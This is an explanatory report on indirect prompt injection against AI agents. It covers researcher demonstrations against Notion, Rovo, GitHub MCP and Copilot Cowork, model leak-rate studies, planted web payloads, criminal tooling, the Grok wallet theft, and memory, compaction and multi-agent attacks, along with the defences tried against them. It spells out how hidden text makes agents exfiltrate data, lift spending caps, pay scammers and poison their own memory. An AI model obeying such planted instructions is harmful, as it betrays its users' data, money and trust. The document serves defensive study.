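Version 3.0 of Notion, a program for shared notes and databases, added agents that can carry out tasks on their own. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes how the company CodeIntegrity tested them. In the test, a user uploaded a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report and asked for a summary. The agent followed instructions hidden in the PDF and sent client data to an outside server, using a search tool that could also open web addresses.

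Notion replied on 22 September 2025 that it had improved its detection of injected text, including text in attached files. Users would now have to approve a suspicious link, or one the model had written, before an agent opened it. Administrators could also switch off the agents' web access.

hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026) summarises a January 2026 PromptArmor report in which a planted instruction caused Notion AI to leak the contents of a hiring tracker through an image. Notion warned the user about the outside address, but the browser had already requested the image, so refusing approval did not prevent the leak.

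Rovo is Atlassian's agent for its business products, including Jira, where companies track tasks in tickets, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploaded a guide found online and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. The guide contained hidden instructions. Without asking for approval, Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to a web address and opened it, which put the data in the attacker's log.

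Rovo could still leak data after an organisation switched off web search, because the setting left it with the tool that opens web addresses. An administrator might reasonably have thought that the setting took the agent offline. Rovo also displayed images in its answers, which gave an attacker a second way to extract data. PromptArmor reported this to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further for more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

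The name of a setting is poor evidence of what it blocks. "Web search" included opening web addresses in Notion but not in Rovo. The reliable test is whether the agent can still cause any computer outside the company to receive text the model has written.

### A pull request and a note to oneself

The other two agents leaked data through actions that seemed to stay within the user's own account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test of GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read and change a user's code projects. The researchers made a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, then planted instructions in an issue on the public repository, as any outsider could have done.

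When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on a public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the imaginary user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop, the program the researchers used, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose to allow them all.

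Invariant Labs did not consider this a fault in the server's code, because the server had read issues, opened repositories and created a pull request as designed, with the user's permissions. The researchers concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone and suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would block the combination of actions while still allowing each one, but it would also hinder a programmer whose task involves two projects.

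GitHub has since added protections to both what agents send and what they read. In August 2025, it began to scan what agents send to public repositories and to block passwords and other credentials by default (GitHub, 2025). The company warned that this would not stop leaks of other kinds of information. A salary, for instance, would still get through. In December, it introduced an optional "lockdown" mode, which hides text in public repositories from the agent if the person who wrote it doesn't have permission to change the code (GitHub, 2025). It also began to remove invisible text from issues and pull requests by default. Lockdown would keep a stranger's planted issue away from the agent, but it would also hide strangers' genuine bug reports, which a programmer may want the agent to read.

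Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that works across a company's files, mail and chats, leaked data through messages to its own user. Microsoft's documentation says that Cowork asks permission before it sends an e-mail or posts a chat message in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that it doesn't ask when the recipient is the user. Such a message can still leak data because it can contain images from outside websites, which load when the user opens it in Teams or Outlook.

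In PromptArmor's test, the planted text was in a skill, a file of instructions that a user adds so the agent can do a particular job. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent obtained download links for recent files and placed them in the image addresses of a Teams message. Anyone with such a link can download the file without logging in, so the image addresses only had to contain short links, not whole documents.

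The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor ran it first with a setting that switches automatically between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and then with Opus 4.7 alone. Opus 4.7, the more capable model, leaked more because it searched more thoroughly for recent documents.

PromptArmor describes this as a design risk, not a specific bug, and suggests some ways administrators can reduce it. They can cut back users' permissions, which also limits the agent's. They can also block downloads of sensitive files, but then staff can no longer print those files or open them in Word and Excel. PromptArmor's later report, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, describes a separate flaw through which an attacker could run commands in the agent's supposedly isolated workspace.

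### Demonstrations and known thefts

All seven leaks were demonstrations by security researchers, and the published accounts report no criminal theft. Microsoft made the clearest statement, about EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft runs the service, so it is well placed to know. Salesforce was more cautious and advised its customers to check their existing leads for unusual submissions.

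The discoverers also have a commercial interest. Invariant Labs, Aim Security and PromptArmor used their reports to advertise products or services that protect against such leaks. This is a reason to be careful with words like "critical", but less of a reason to doubt that the leaks worked, since Microsoft, Salesforce and Superhuman all changed their products in response to the reports.

The lack of known thefts is only modestly reassuring, because a successful one could be hard to detect. When PromptArmor reopened the conversation with Rovo, the chat showed the suggested ticket updates but no sign of the leak. Copilot Cowork's record of its actions did not show the malicious part of the Teams message. When data leaks through an image, the evidence may be one request among the thousands a browser makes in a day, perhaps to a server the company trusts. Attackers have also shown interest in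 targeting agents. Zscaler found payment scams that planted instructions for agents on real websites.

### Company files and web search in one agent

Case reports show that a particular product can leak data, but they provide little evidence of how the choice of model affects the risk. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compares many models given the same job and the same attacks. The researchers, from the University of Augsburg and the companies Smart Labs AI and Open Hippo, built an agent that could look things up in a company's internal files and read web pages. The files contained a secret about a fictional Project Alpha.

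In each attempt, a user asked the agent to summarise a blog post about artificial intelligence. The post contained hidden instructions to find the secret and send it out by opening a web address. The researchers ran the server at that address and counted an attempt as successful if the secret arrived there. Success therefore required all three events of a leak, and an agent that looked up the secret but never sent it counted as safe.

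One study tested 28 models with 89 attack texts, many of them public for years. It used each text in its original form and in 11 altered versions, making 1,068 attempts against each model.

| Model | Attempts that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
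| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% |

The table gives 12 of the 28 results. Across all the models, the average leak rate was about 7.5%, but Grok 4 alone accounted for a third of the successful attacks. Half the models leaked the secret in fewer than 2% of attempts, and six never did.

Larger models were not consistently safer. Qwen3 235B, with about seven times as many parameters as Qwen3 32B, leaked more than three times as often. In the Hermes 4 family, the model with 405 billion parameters leaked less often (0.1%) than the one with 70 billion (6.0%). Models from the same company tended to have similar results, so Rall and colleagues concluded that safeguards and training matter more than size. They credit the strong results of OpenAI's models to training that teaches a model to rank instructions by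 their source. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it did not vary the training.

The percentages come from a test that favored the attacker in three ways. The agent had only the protections built into the model, whereas a commercial product would usually have others. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, while a real attacker would first have to get the page into the agent's search results. The planted text also named the project whose secret it was meant to extract, and an outsider might not know that name.

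Other choices made the attacks look weaker than they would be in practice. The altered versions did worse than the originals, so an attacker who used only the originals would have succeeded more often than the table suggests. Rall and colleagues also tried each version only once per model, whereas a real attacker can try again, and a model may respond differently to the same text.

A model that resists every attack in a study can still leak data to an attack tailored to a particular product. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all 1,068 attempts in the study by Rall and colleagues, but the same model sent out client data in CodeIntegrity's demonstration against Notion. The study used a set of general attack texts, whereas CodeIntegrity wrote a document to suit the product and the task its user was likely to request.

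## What else a hijacked agent can be made to do

A leak damages confidentiality, one of the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. The other two are integrity, which means that a system's records are correct and its actions are the ones authorised people wanted, and availability, which means that the system works when people need it. A hijacked agent can damage either of these without leaking any information.

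### A changed account number

Suppose the invoice e-mail leads the clerk's agent to replace the account number in the supplier's record with the attacker's. The agent then checks the invoice against the budget, pays it and sends a reply. The budget and the salaries stay secret, but the company has paid the attacker and still owes the real supplier.

The damage continues after the agent has finished, because the account number on file is now wrong. Comparing the next invoice with that number won't reveal the fraud, so an employee who makes next month's payment by hand and checks the number carefully could pay the attacker again.

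The lethal trifecta is about data theft, so removing one part of it usually doesn't help here. The agent needs no private documents to make the payment, and the order would reach the bank through an approved tool even if the company blocked the agent's outgoing messages. A payment tool can send money to the wrong account even if it has no room for a line of text to the payee, which is the feature that could make the order a form of external communication. Keeping untrusted content away from the agent would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from reading invoices.

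### Permissions and repairs

The harm depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani contrasts a low-risk browser assistant that can only summarise pages with an agent that can send e-mail, run commands or make payments. The table applies this idea to the accounts office and also shows whether the company could repair the damage.

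| Outcome | Permission that makes it possible | Example in the accounts office | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong party | Making payments or editing payees' details | The attacker receives the supplier's money | Sometimes, if the bank or the recipient cooperates |
| Altered record | Writing to files or a database | The supplier's account number changes | Yes, if someone notices and a correct copy exists |
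| Deleted record | Deleting files or database entries | Last year's invoices disappear | Yes, from a backup that the agent could not reach |
| Attacker's code runs | Running commands or installing software | A malicious program starts on the clerk's computer | Only partly, since the program may have acted elsewhere |
| False or slanted answer | Reading outside text and answering | The agent reports that an inflated invoice is within budget | The answer, yes, but perhaps not a decision based on it |
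| Task stalls or fails | Reading outside text, or using tools without a limit | The invoice goes unpaid | Usually, by running the task again, though the time and computing costs are gone |

### Payments

A bank can sometimes stop or recall a transfer if the customer reports it quickly. Cryptocurrency transfers usually involve no bank, so the victim depends on the recipient being willing to return the money.

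A bank may also refuse to bear the loss. According to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), customers of the US bank Wells Fargo are responsible from 24 November 2026 for what their AI agents do in their accounts, even when the agent makes a mistake. Several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that the banks are telling customers they are responsible for hacked agents as well as mistaken ones. A customer whose agent was hijacked may therefore have no stronger claim against the bank than one whose agent made a mistake.

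A spending cap limits the loss only if the agent can't raise it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed the user's policies and lifted spending caps. A cap that the bank enforces would be safer than one in the agent's settings.

### Records and code

An agent that can write to a database can corrupt it. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes attacks on agents connected to databases and proposes the name "return-to-tool" for injections that turn an agent's authorised tools against the person it serves. These attacks set off no alerts, because each action is within the agent's privileges. Trend Micro adds that one vulnerable connector for PostgreSQL, a common database program, had more than 100,000 downloads. That figure shows how widely the connector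 has spread but doesn't measure the number of victims, since one company may download it many times.

A small alteration may be worse than a deletion, because people tend to notice deletions and can restore the data from a good backup. If the agent changes a supplier's account number and nobody notices for three months, the company's recent backups will contain the wrong number too. Even deletion can be permanent if the agent has access to the backups. One payload (text planted to carry out an attack) that Sewani found tried to get agents to delete a folder that appeared to hold backups.

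Permission to run commands is the broadest in the table. The attacker's program can do whatever the user's account can, so it can also alter records, steal files or stop the machine from working. Restoring the files doesn't show what else the program did. The company may have to rebuild the computer and change every password the program could have read.

An agent can run hostile code even if nobody has planted an instruction for it. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, from August 2026, covers research into llms.txt files, which website owners publish to guide language models around their sites. On 120 domains, the researchers found that these files referred to things nobody had claimed, which a criminal could then claim. An agent that followed the outdated documentation could then install malware. This isn't clearly a hijack, since whoever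 wrote the documentation meant no harm and the agent is doing what its user wants. The same permission makes it dangerous, though, and a filter for malicious instructions would probably find none.

### False and slanted answers

A hijacked agent can mislead its user without any special permission, as long as it reads a stranger's text and answers the user's questions. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested an e-mail summariser that had no added protection. Gibney fixed the criteria for success in advance and ran the program on ordinary e-mails and on e-mails with hidden instructions. The hidden instructions took over the summary every time. Someone who relies on a summary may never open the e-mail, and so has nothing to compare the summary with. But Gibney tested only one unprotected program in a laboratory, so the result is weak evidence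 about commercial products.

A false answer can also be the first step of a fraud against the user. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a flaw that their company, Blue41, found while testing the assistant of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant would read the description and deliver a personalised phishing message. The customer would see the message inside the bank's own app, and so have more reason to trust it than an e-mail from a stranger. Vissers and Van hamme do not describe a real attack.

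Hidden instructions can also make an agent that screens job applicants favour one of them. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a personal website with hidden text telling AI screeners to rate its owner as extremely qualified. It also cites earlier cases in which applicants hid such text in their résumés and scientists hid it in papers to get favourable reviews. An employer who discovers the trick can screen the applicants again, but if the job has already gone to the wrong person, the rejected candidates have probably moved on and are unlikely to learn why they were rejected.

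Other planted text is advertising. Unit 42 found a spa's website containing instructions for models to give only positive reviews, and a fake betting company site containing instructions to recommend it as the official one. Zscaler found a similar site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tested 26 models on it. None accepted the fake site as genuine when they could also see the real one. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and another accepted it when it appeared alone. A clerk's agent would be harder to fool if it had the company's own record of the supplier, as long as nobody had altered that record.

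### Tasks that stall or fail

Some website owners want to stop agents from reading their pages. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes one who tried to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their resources or make them give up. Unit 42 found a page with instructions to write one word millions of times, which it considers a minor nuisance, and another with commands intended to crash the reader's computer and delete its files. The destructive commands work only if the agent can run them, whereas repeating a word requires only a model that produces text.

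An attacker can also try to make the model refuse to answer. Two of the payloads in Sewani's report were designed to do this. Sewani notes that silencing an AI can be useful to someone who wants to obstruct content moderation or a review. In the accounts office, an agent that refused to process an invoice would delay a payment, though the clerk could process the invoice by hand if the agent reported the problem.

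An attacker can also make an agent run up large costs. In a study called *Beyond Max Tokens*, reported in Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026), attackers drew agents into long chains of tool calls. The cost of one request rose by up to 658 times, and the agent still completed its task. Because the answer is correct, the user has no reason to complain until the bill arrives or the agent has used up its budget and can't do any other work. Limiting the number of tool calls would contain the cost, but too low a limit would also interrupt legitimate long tasks.

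### What people have planted on the web

Google tried to measure how common injections are on ordinary websites. It searched for phrases typical of prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as real attacks. So Google used its Gemini model to classify each match by its intent and by whether the text was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

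Much of the rest was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep agents away. Detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

The 32% is a relative increase, and Google doesn't say how many pages it represents, so the rise could be from a very small base. The figure counts planted text and doesn't show whether any agent obeyed it. Google also found little sophistication in the injections. Only a few aimed at stealing data, and the example it gives was a website author's experiment. It considered the file-deletion attempts unlikely to succeed. But the archive leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases can miss unfamiliar attacks. The figure is decent evidence of growing interest, but it can't be used to estimate losses.

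Unit 42 used data from its own security systems to study prompt injections on the web. The most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Of the twelve cases it describes in detail, four sought money through a paid subscription, a donation, the purchase of a pair of running shoes and a transfer of $5,000.

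Unit 42 ranks these cases by how much harm they would do if they worked, because it has little information about which ones did. A crude instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no current model would obey it. Unit 42 writes that criminals are "actively" weaponising injections, which fairly describes what they have planted. Its most elaborate example was a page advertising military glasses at a fake discount, with 24 separate injections meant to win approval from an AI that reviews advertisements. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in real use.

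Sewani's ten payloads, published in April 2026, are a similar mixture. Two were meant to obtain payments, two to make the model refuse, and three to redirect readers or change what the model wrote. The other three were meant to delete files, obtain a secret key and send an agent to a site's administration page. Sewani describes them as weaponised too, but at least one, an instruction to credit the website's author and insert the word "cows" into summaries, looks more like a joke.

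Sewani and Unit 42 both list the same $5,000 request, so adding up cases from different reports would count some attackers twice. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects organised tooling.

The payment scam that Zscaler reported is better evidence of organisation. The attacker built a page that looked like software documentation and filled it with search terms so that agents would find it. In hidden text, the attacker told agents they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The attacker's GitHub account had ten repositories leading to similar sites, including the running-shoe site in Unit 42's list. The page also showed the payment options to human visitors, so the attacker wasn't relying on agents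 alone.

To test the trick, Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and used no real money. Four of the 26 models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's usual spending limits. A low price would also make a theft easier to overlook in a company's accounts.

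Criminals can now buy tools for prompt injection. *Notes from Underground*, a report by the security company Proofpoint, describes programs sold on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The programs produce e-mails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Cybersecurity Dive and Underhill (2026) covered the findings in August 2026 in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Calendar invitations are troubling because some calendars add them automatically, so an agent may read one before the user has accepted it.

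Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would act on the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It also says that most reports of prompt injection still come from research rather than observed crimes, because criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. The advertised price shows that sellers expect customers, but it doesn't prove that the tools work.

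### Known losses

None of these five investigations identified a victim. Zscaler came closest, because it saw payments arriving in the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet. But the payments were larger than the page requested, so they may have come from earlier frauds.

The lack of reported victims is somewhat more informative here than it is for leaks. A company may never learn that someone copied a file, but a supplier that hasn't been paid will ask for its money. Even then, an investigator might blame ordinary invoice fraud without checking whether an agent had changed the account number. Slanted answers are even harder to detect because a bad recommendation doesn't leave anyone with a missing payment to report.

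As of December 2026, the clearest reported loss was from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Bankr, a service that lets users manage cryptocurrency through an AI agent, had created the wallet automatically. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that in May 2026 an attacker used messages on the social network X to transfer about $150,000 in tokens out of it. The attacker had first unlocked the agent's transfer tools. According to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Grok's X account controlled it entirely.

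The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, values the drained funds at $150,000 to $200,000 and lists the harm as having occurred. Bankr says it has recovered about 80% of the money, and the rest is in dispute.

This attack differed somewhat from the one on the clerk, because the attacker wrote to Grok openly and didn't have to wait for an innocent user to ask for help with a document. But Bankr's agent acted on instructions from Grok's account, and a stranger could influence what that account posted.

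## How a hijack develops over steps, sessions and agents

A hijack in a short task ends quickly, but a longer task gives planted text more time to influence the agent. The text can stay in the context for dozens of steps, end up in a summary or saved note, or reach another agent in a report. Along the way, it can lose the label that marked it as coming from an untrusted source.

### Salary file first or e-mail first

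Suppose the clerk gives the agent two jobs in one session, a payroll check and the reply to the supplier. The agent now has a good reason to open the salary file, and the order of the jobs determines what the attacker has to achieve.

If the payroll check comes first, the salaries are already in the context when the agent opens the supplier's e-mail. The planted line only has to make the agent copy some of them into a reply it was going to write anyway. The list of tool calls looks normal, because the agent opened the salary file on the clerk's instructions before it had read anything hostile. Closing the file at that point would be too late, so the company would have to check the reply or start the second job in a fresh context. The study of a simulated banking agent mentioned earlier looked for leaks of data the agent had already seen.

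If the agent reads the supplier's e-mail before the salary file, it has no salaries to copy yet. The planted line has to get the agent to open the file, and the harness can refuse that call. A company could bar the agent from confidential files once it has read outside mail, but that rule would also block the payroll check, the second task the clerk gave the agent. If the company makes an exception, the salaries enter a context that still contains the supplier's line. By then the agent has already sent its reply, so it would need another way to get the data out, such as a second e-mail, which somebody might notice.

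### Why early text succeeds more often

The model rereads its context at every step, so injected text has more chances to work if the agent reads it early. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on undefended agents in AgentDojo by the round of tool calls in which the agent first read the injected text. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded for each round.

| Length of task | Read in round 1 | Read in round 2 | Read in round 3 | Read in round 4 |
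|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 15.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 rounds | 40.3% | 35.0% | 0% | – |
| 4 rounds | 60.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 0% |

The zero at the end of each row is unsurprising, since an agent that reads the injected text in its last round has few or no tool calls left to carry out its instructions. Timing may not explain the whole drop, because tasks that begin with reading e-mail may also differ in other ways from tasks that end with it.

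*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test on longer tasks, which averaged about 16 steps. The test kept the type of attack the same and varied how early the agent would come across it. Attacks placed earlier consistently succeeded more often.

Many hijacked agents don't act at once. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in tests of a small model, only 29% of hijacked runs acted in the same step in which the agent read the injected text. A monitor that checked only the next tool call would have missed most of them. Moving the list of tools to after the newest tool result reduced attack success from 48% to 29%.

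In data theft, injected text that the agent reads late can influence fewer of the agent's steps, but the context is more likely to already contain confidential data. None of these tests separates the two effects.

### When a summary replaces the history

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. The summary combines what the user asked for, what the documents contained and what the agent did. A line such as "pay the supplier at the new account" can end up in the summary with no sign of whether the clerk or the supplier wrote it.

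*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects defences that depend on knowing what the user said. One such defence is Progent. Before the agent calls any tools, a model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the permitted actions. Ordinary software then enforces the policy. If the clerk only asks how much the office spent in March, the policy permits no payments, however persuasive the planted text is.

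A single policy doesn't suit a session with several requests. When the researchers fixed the policy at the first request, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when each request had a new policy. They therefore had Progent write a new policy for each request, taking the latest user message as the request.

But after compaction, the latest user message may not come from the user. Claude Code and Codex both insert the summary into the conversation as a user message, and did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded.

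In the researchers' main example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment. The session is then compacted, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker, and the software enforces this policy correctly.

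When a small model wrote the summaries, the Progent defence made almost no difference after compaction. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and in 33 of 100 with no defence. Progent failed because of where the summary was placed. Summaries supplied as user messages led to a policy that named the attacker's account or address in 16 of 30 cases. When the researchers supplied the same summaries as tool results, the policy didn't change in any of 28 cases.

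Better models write summaries that are safer against injected instructions. Two newer OpenAI models flagged these instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they seldom flagged false information written as plain data. In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number but contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent, and a model wrote a policy based on the summary. The policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with a newer one. A policy based on the user's own words never allowed it.

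Fei and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what better summaries can achieve:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here p_L is the probability that the policy allows a payment to the account in a document when a legitimate sender wrote the document, and p_A is the same probability when the attacker wrote it. P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text the system reads in those two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the best test could tell them apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the attacker's notice looks exactly like a landlord's real one, TV is 0, and any system that relies on the text alone must accept forged notices as often as genuine ones. Injected instructions are easier to catch because a genuine notice has no reason to give orders to an AI model.

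The researchers solve this by giving the agent and the model that writes the policy different inputs. The agent still works from the summary, while the policy model reads only the user's original messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and keeps the messages word for word through compaction. If one is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions.

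In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, 7 attacks succeeded without this gate and none succeeded with it while the agent was working from the summary. The agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks with the gate and the summary supplied as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction. Most of that loss comes from the compaction, since the agent completed 18 tasks when the summary was supplied the same way without the gate.

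The gate doesn't help if the clerk tells the agent to pay whichever account the invoice names, because that lets the supplier choose the account. The researchers also tested the gate on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a commercial product.

OpenAI has already made a simpler change to Codex. A reviewer called Guardian checks the agent's riskier actions against what the user authorised. Since 15 October 2026, it has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues gave both versions of Guardian tampered summaries, the older one approved 5 of 33 malicious calls and the newer one approved none.

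This kind of mistake can happen without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary misrepresented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised.

### Text that lasts into the next session

Starting a new session clears the context, but agents increasingly keep information between sessions. Anthropic lists several places where planted text could persist, including an agent's memory, the project files it reads at startup and the saved state of scheduled tasks. The agent loads the text again each time it starts. Anthropic expects that checking this material at the start of a session will have to become more common.

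Suppose the clerk's agent reads a malicious invoice and saves a note that the supplier has changed banks, along with the new account number. A month later the real supplier e-mails an ordinary invoice, and the agent uses the account number in its note. A filter would find nothing wrong with this e-mail, and deleting the malicious one wouldn't remove the note. If the payment is a scheduled task, there may be nobody watching when it runs.

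*PerMIT* (2026), a proposal for protecting agents' memory, describes Trojan Hippo, an attack that plants text through a single untrusted tool call. The text has no effect until a later session, so a test that ended with the first session would record the attack as a failure.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agents with long-term memory, OpenClaw and Hermes. They used 3,240 test cases to measure whether an agent saved planted text and whether the saved text influenced a later session.

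| Agent | Saved the planted text | Saved text that influenced a later session |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% |

The second percentage counts only cases where the agent had saved the text. Together, the two percentages mean the attack worked from start to finish in roughly one in twenty cases with OpenClaw and more than two in five with Hermes.

Hermes and OpenClaw both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference probably comes from the software around the model. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, which helps it remember what its user wants but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw sees saved information only when it searches its memory.

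Other models might give different results. In the e-mail, chat and web tasks, the researchers also gave the agent the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it. The label may have made the agents more cautious than in normal use. Existing injection filters had particular trouble with planted text that resembled an ordinary fact.

Project files present a similar problem because agents often read them for guidance. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the same injected instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a documentation file as in a code or data file. This is understandable, since documentation is supposed to tell people what to do. If an agent can edit such a file, then once hijacked it can leave instructions there for the next session.

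One precaution is to keep new memories apart until something other than the model approves them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes separate stores for untrusted and trusted memory, with software outside the model controlling what moves between them. The trusted store accepts only structured entries with little authority, so the agent may lose some useful free-form notes. Other designs record where each memory came from and check that record before a tool call.

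### When one agent trusts another

In a large job, an orchestrator agent may divide the work among sub-agents, each with its own context. This can improve security, because a sub-agent can read untrusted text and return only the facts the orchestrator needs.

Wen and colleagues tested a design in which the main agent specifies the form of a sub-agent's answer, such as a name and an e-mail address, before the sub-agent reads any outside text. On GPT-4o-mini, isolating the main agent in this way was enough on its own to reduce attack success from 30.7% to 2.2%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 63.5% to 56.1%. With further checks, attack success fell to 0.8% and task completion rose to 64.4%. The isolation is still incomplete, because an attacker may be able to put their own text in a field meant for a name.

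*L3M* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, restricts the answer much further. A sub-agent with no permissions reads a web page and answers one question with one of three fixed words. A hostile page can still hijack the sub-agent, but it can pass on only the choice of word, which carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The clerk's agent could ask this way whether an invoice is within budget, but it couldn't get the supplier's account number. It would also lose the protection if it opened the invoice itself.

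The orchestrator may trust a sub-agent's report more than it would have trusted the original text, a problem Anthropic calls multi-agent trust escalation. Anthropic says a sub-agent can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts, but that this creates a new route for injection if the system gives the sub-agent's output extra trust because it came from "us". The orchestrator might then follow a planted instruction in the report that it would have ignored on a web page.

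*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that every model tested carried out a malicious command when another agent requested it, including models that had refused the same command from a user or a document. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones. But it shows that a model that resists malicious documents can still obey malicious requests from other agents.

An orchestrator can also trust the wrong sub-agent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case in which one sub-agent examined an untrusted file without running it, and another used a more invasive check. The orchestrator treated the second sub-agent as more authoritative. The file was harmless, but the same procedure would have run a malicious file.

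In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that are secure on their own stay secure when they work together. They used CaMeL, a defence in which the model that plans an agent's actions never sees untrusted data. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One sub-agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction, and another sends messages.

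The planted instruction doesn't change the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator. The orchestrator then includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that e-mails the applicants' details to an outsider. The attack succeeds even though every agent uses CaMeL, because the messaging agent receives the attacker's text as part of a trusted request.

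The researchers fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. They compared three arrangements in a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with origin tracked between agents | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all of these attacks, so tracking origin between agents added little practical protection in this test. But the 0.2% understates the weakness if an attacker knows how the agents pass work to one another and writes text to exploit it. The tracking also made the agents complete fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

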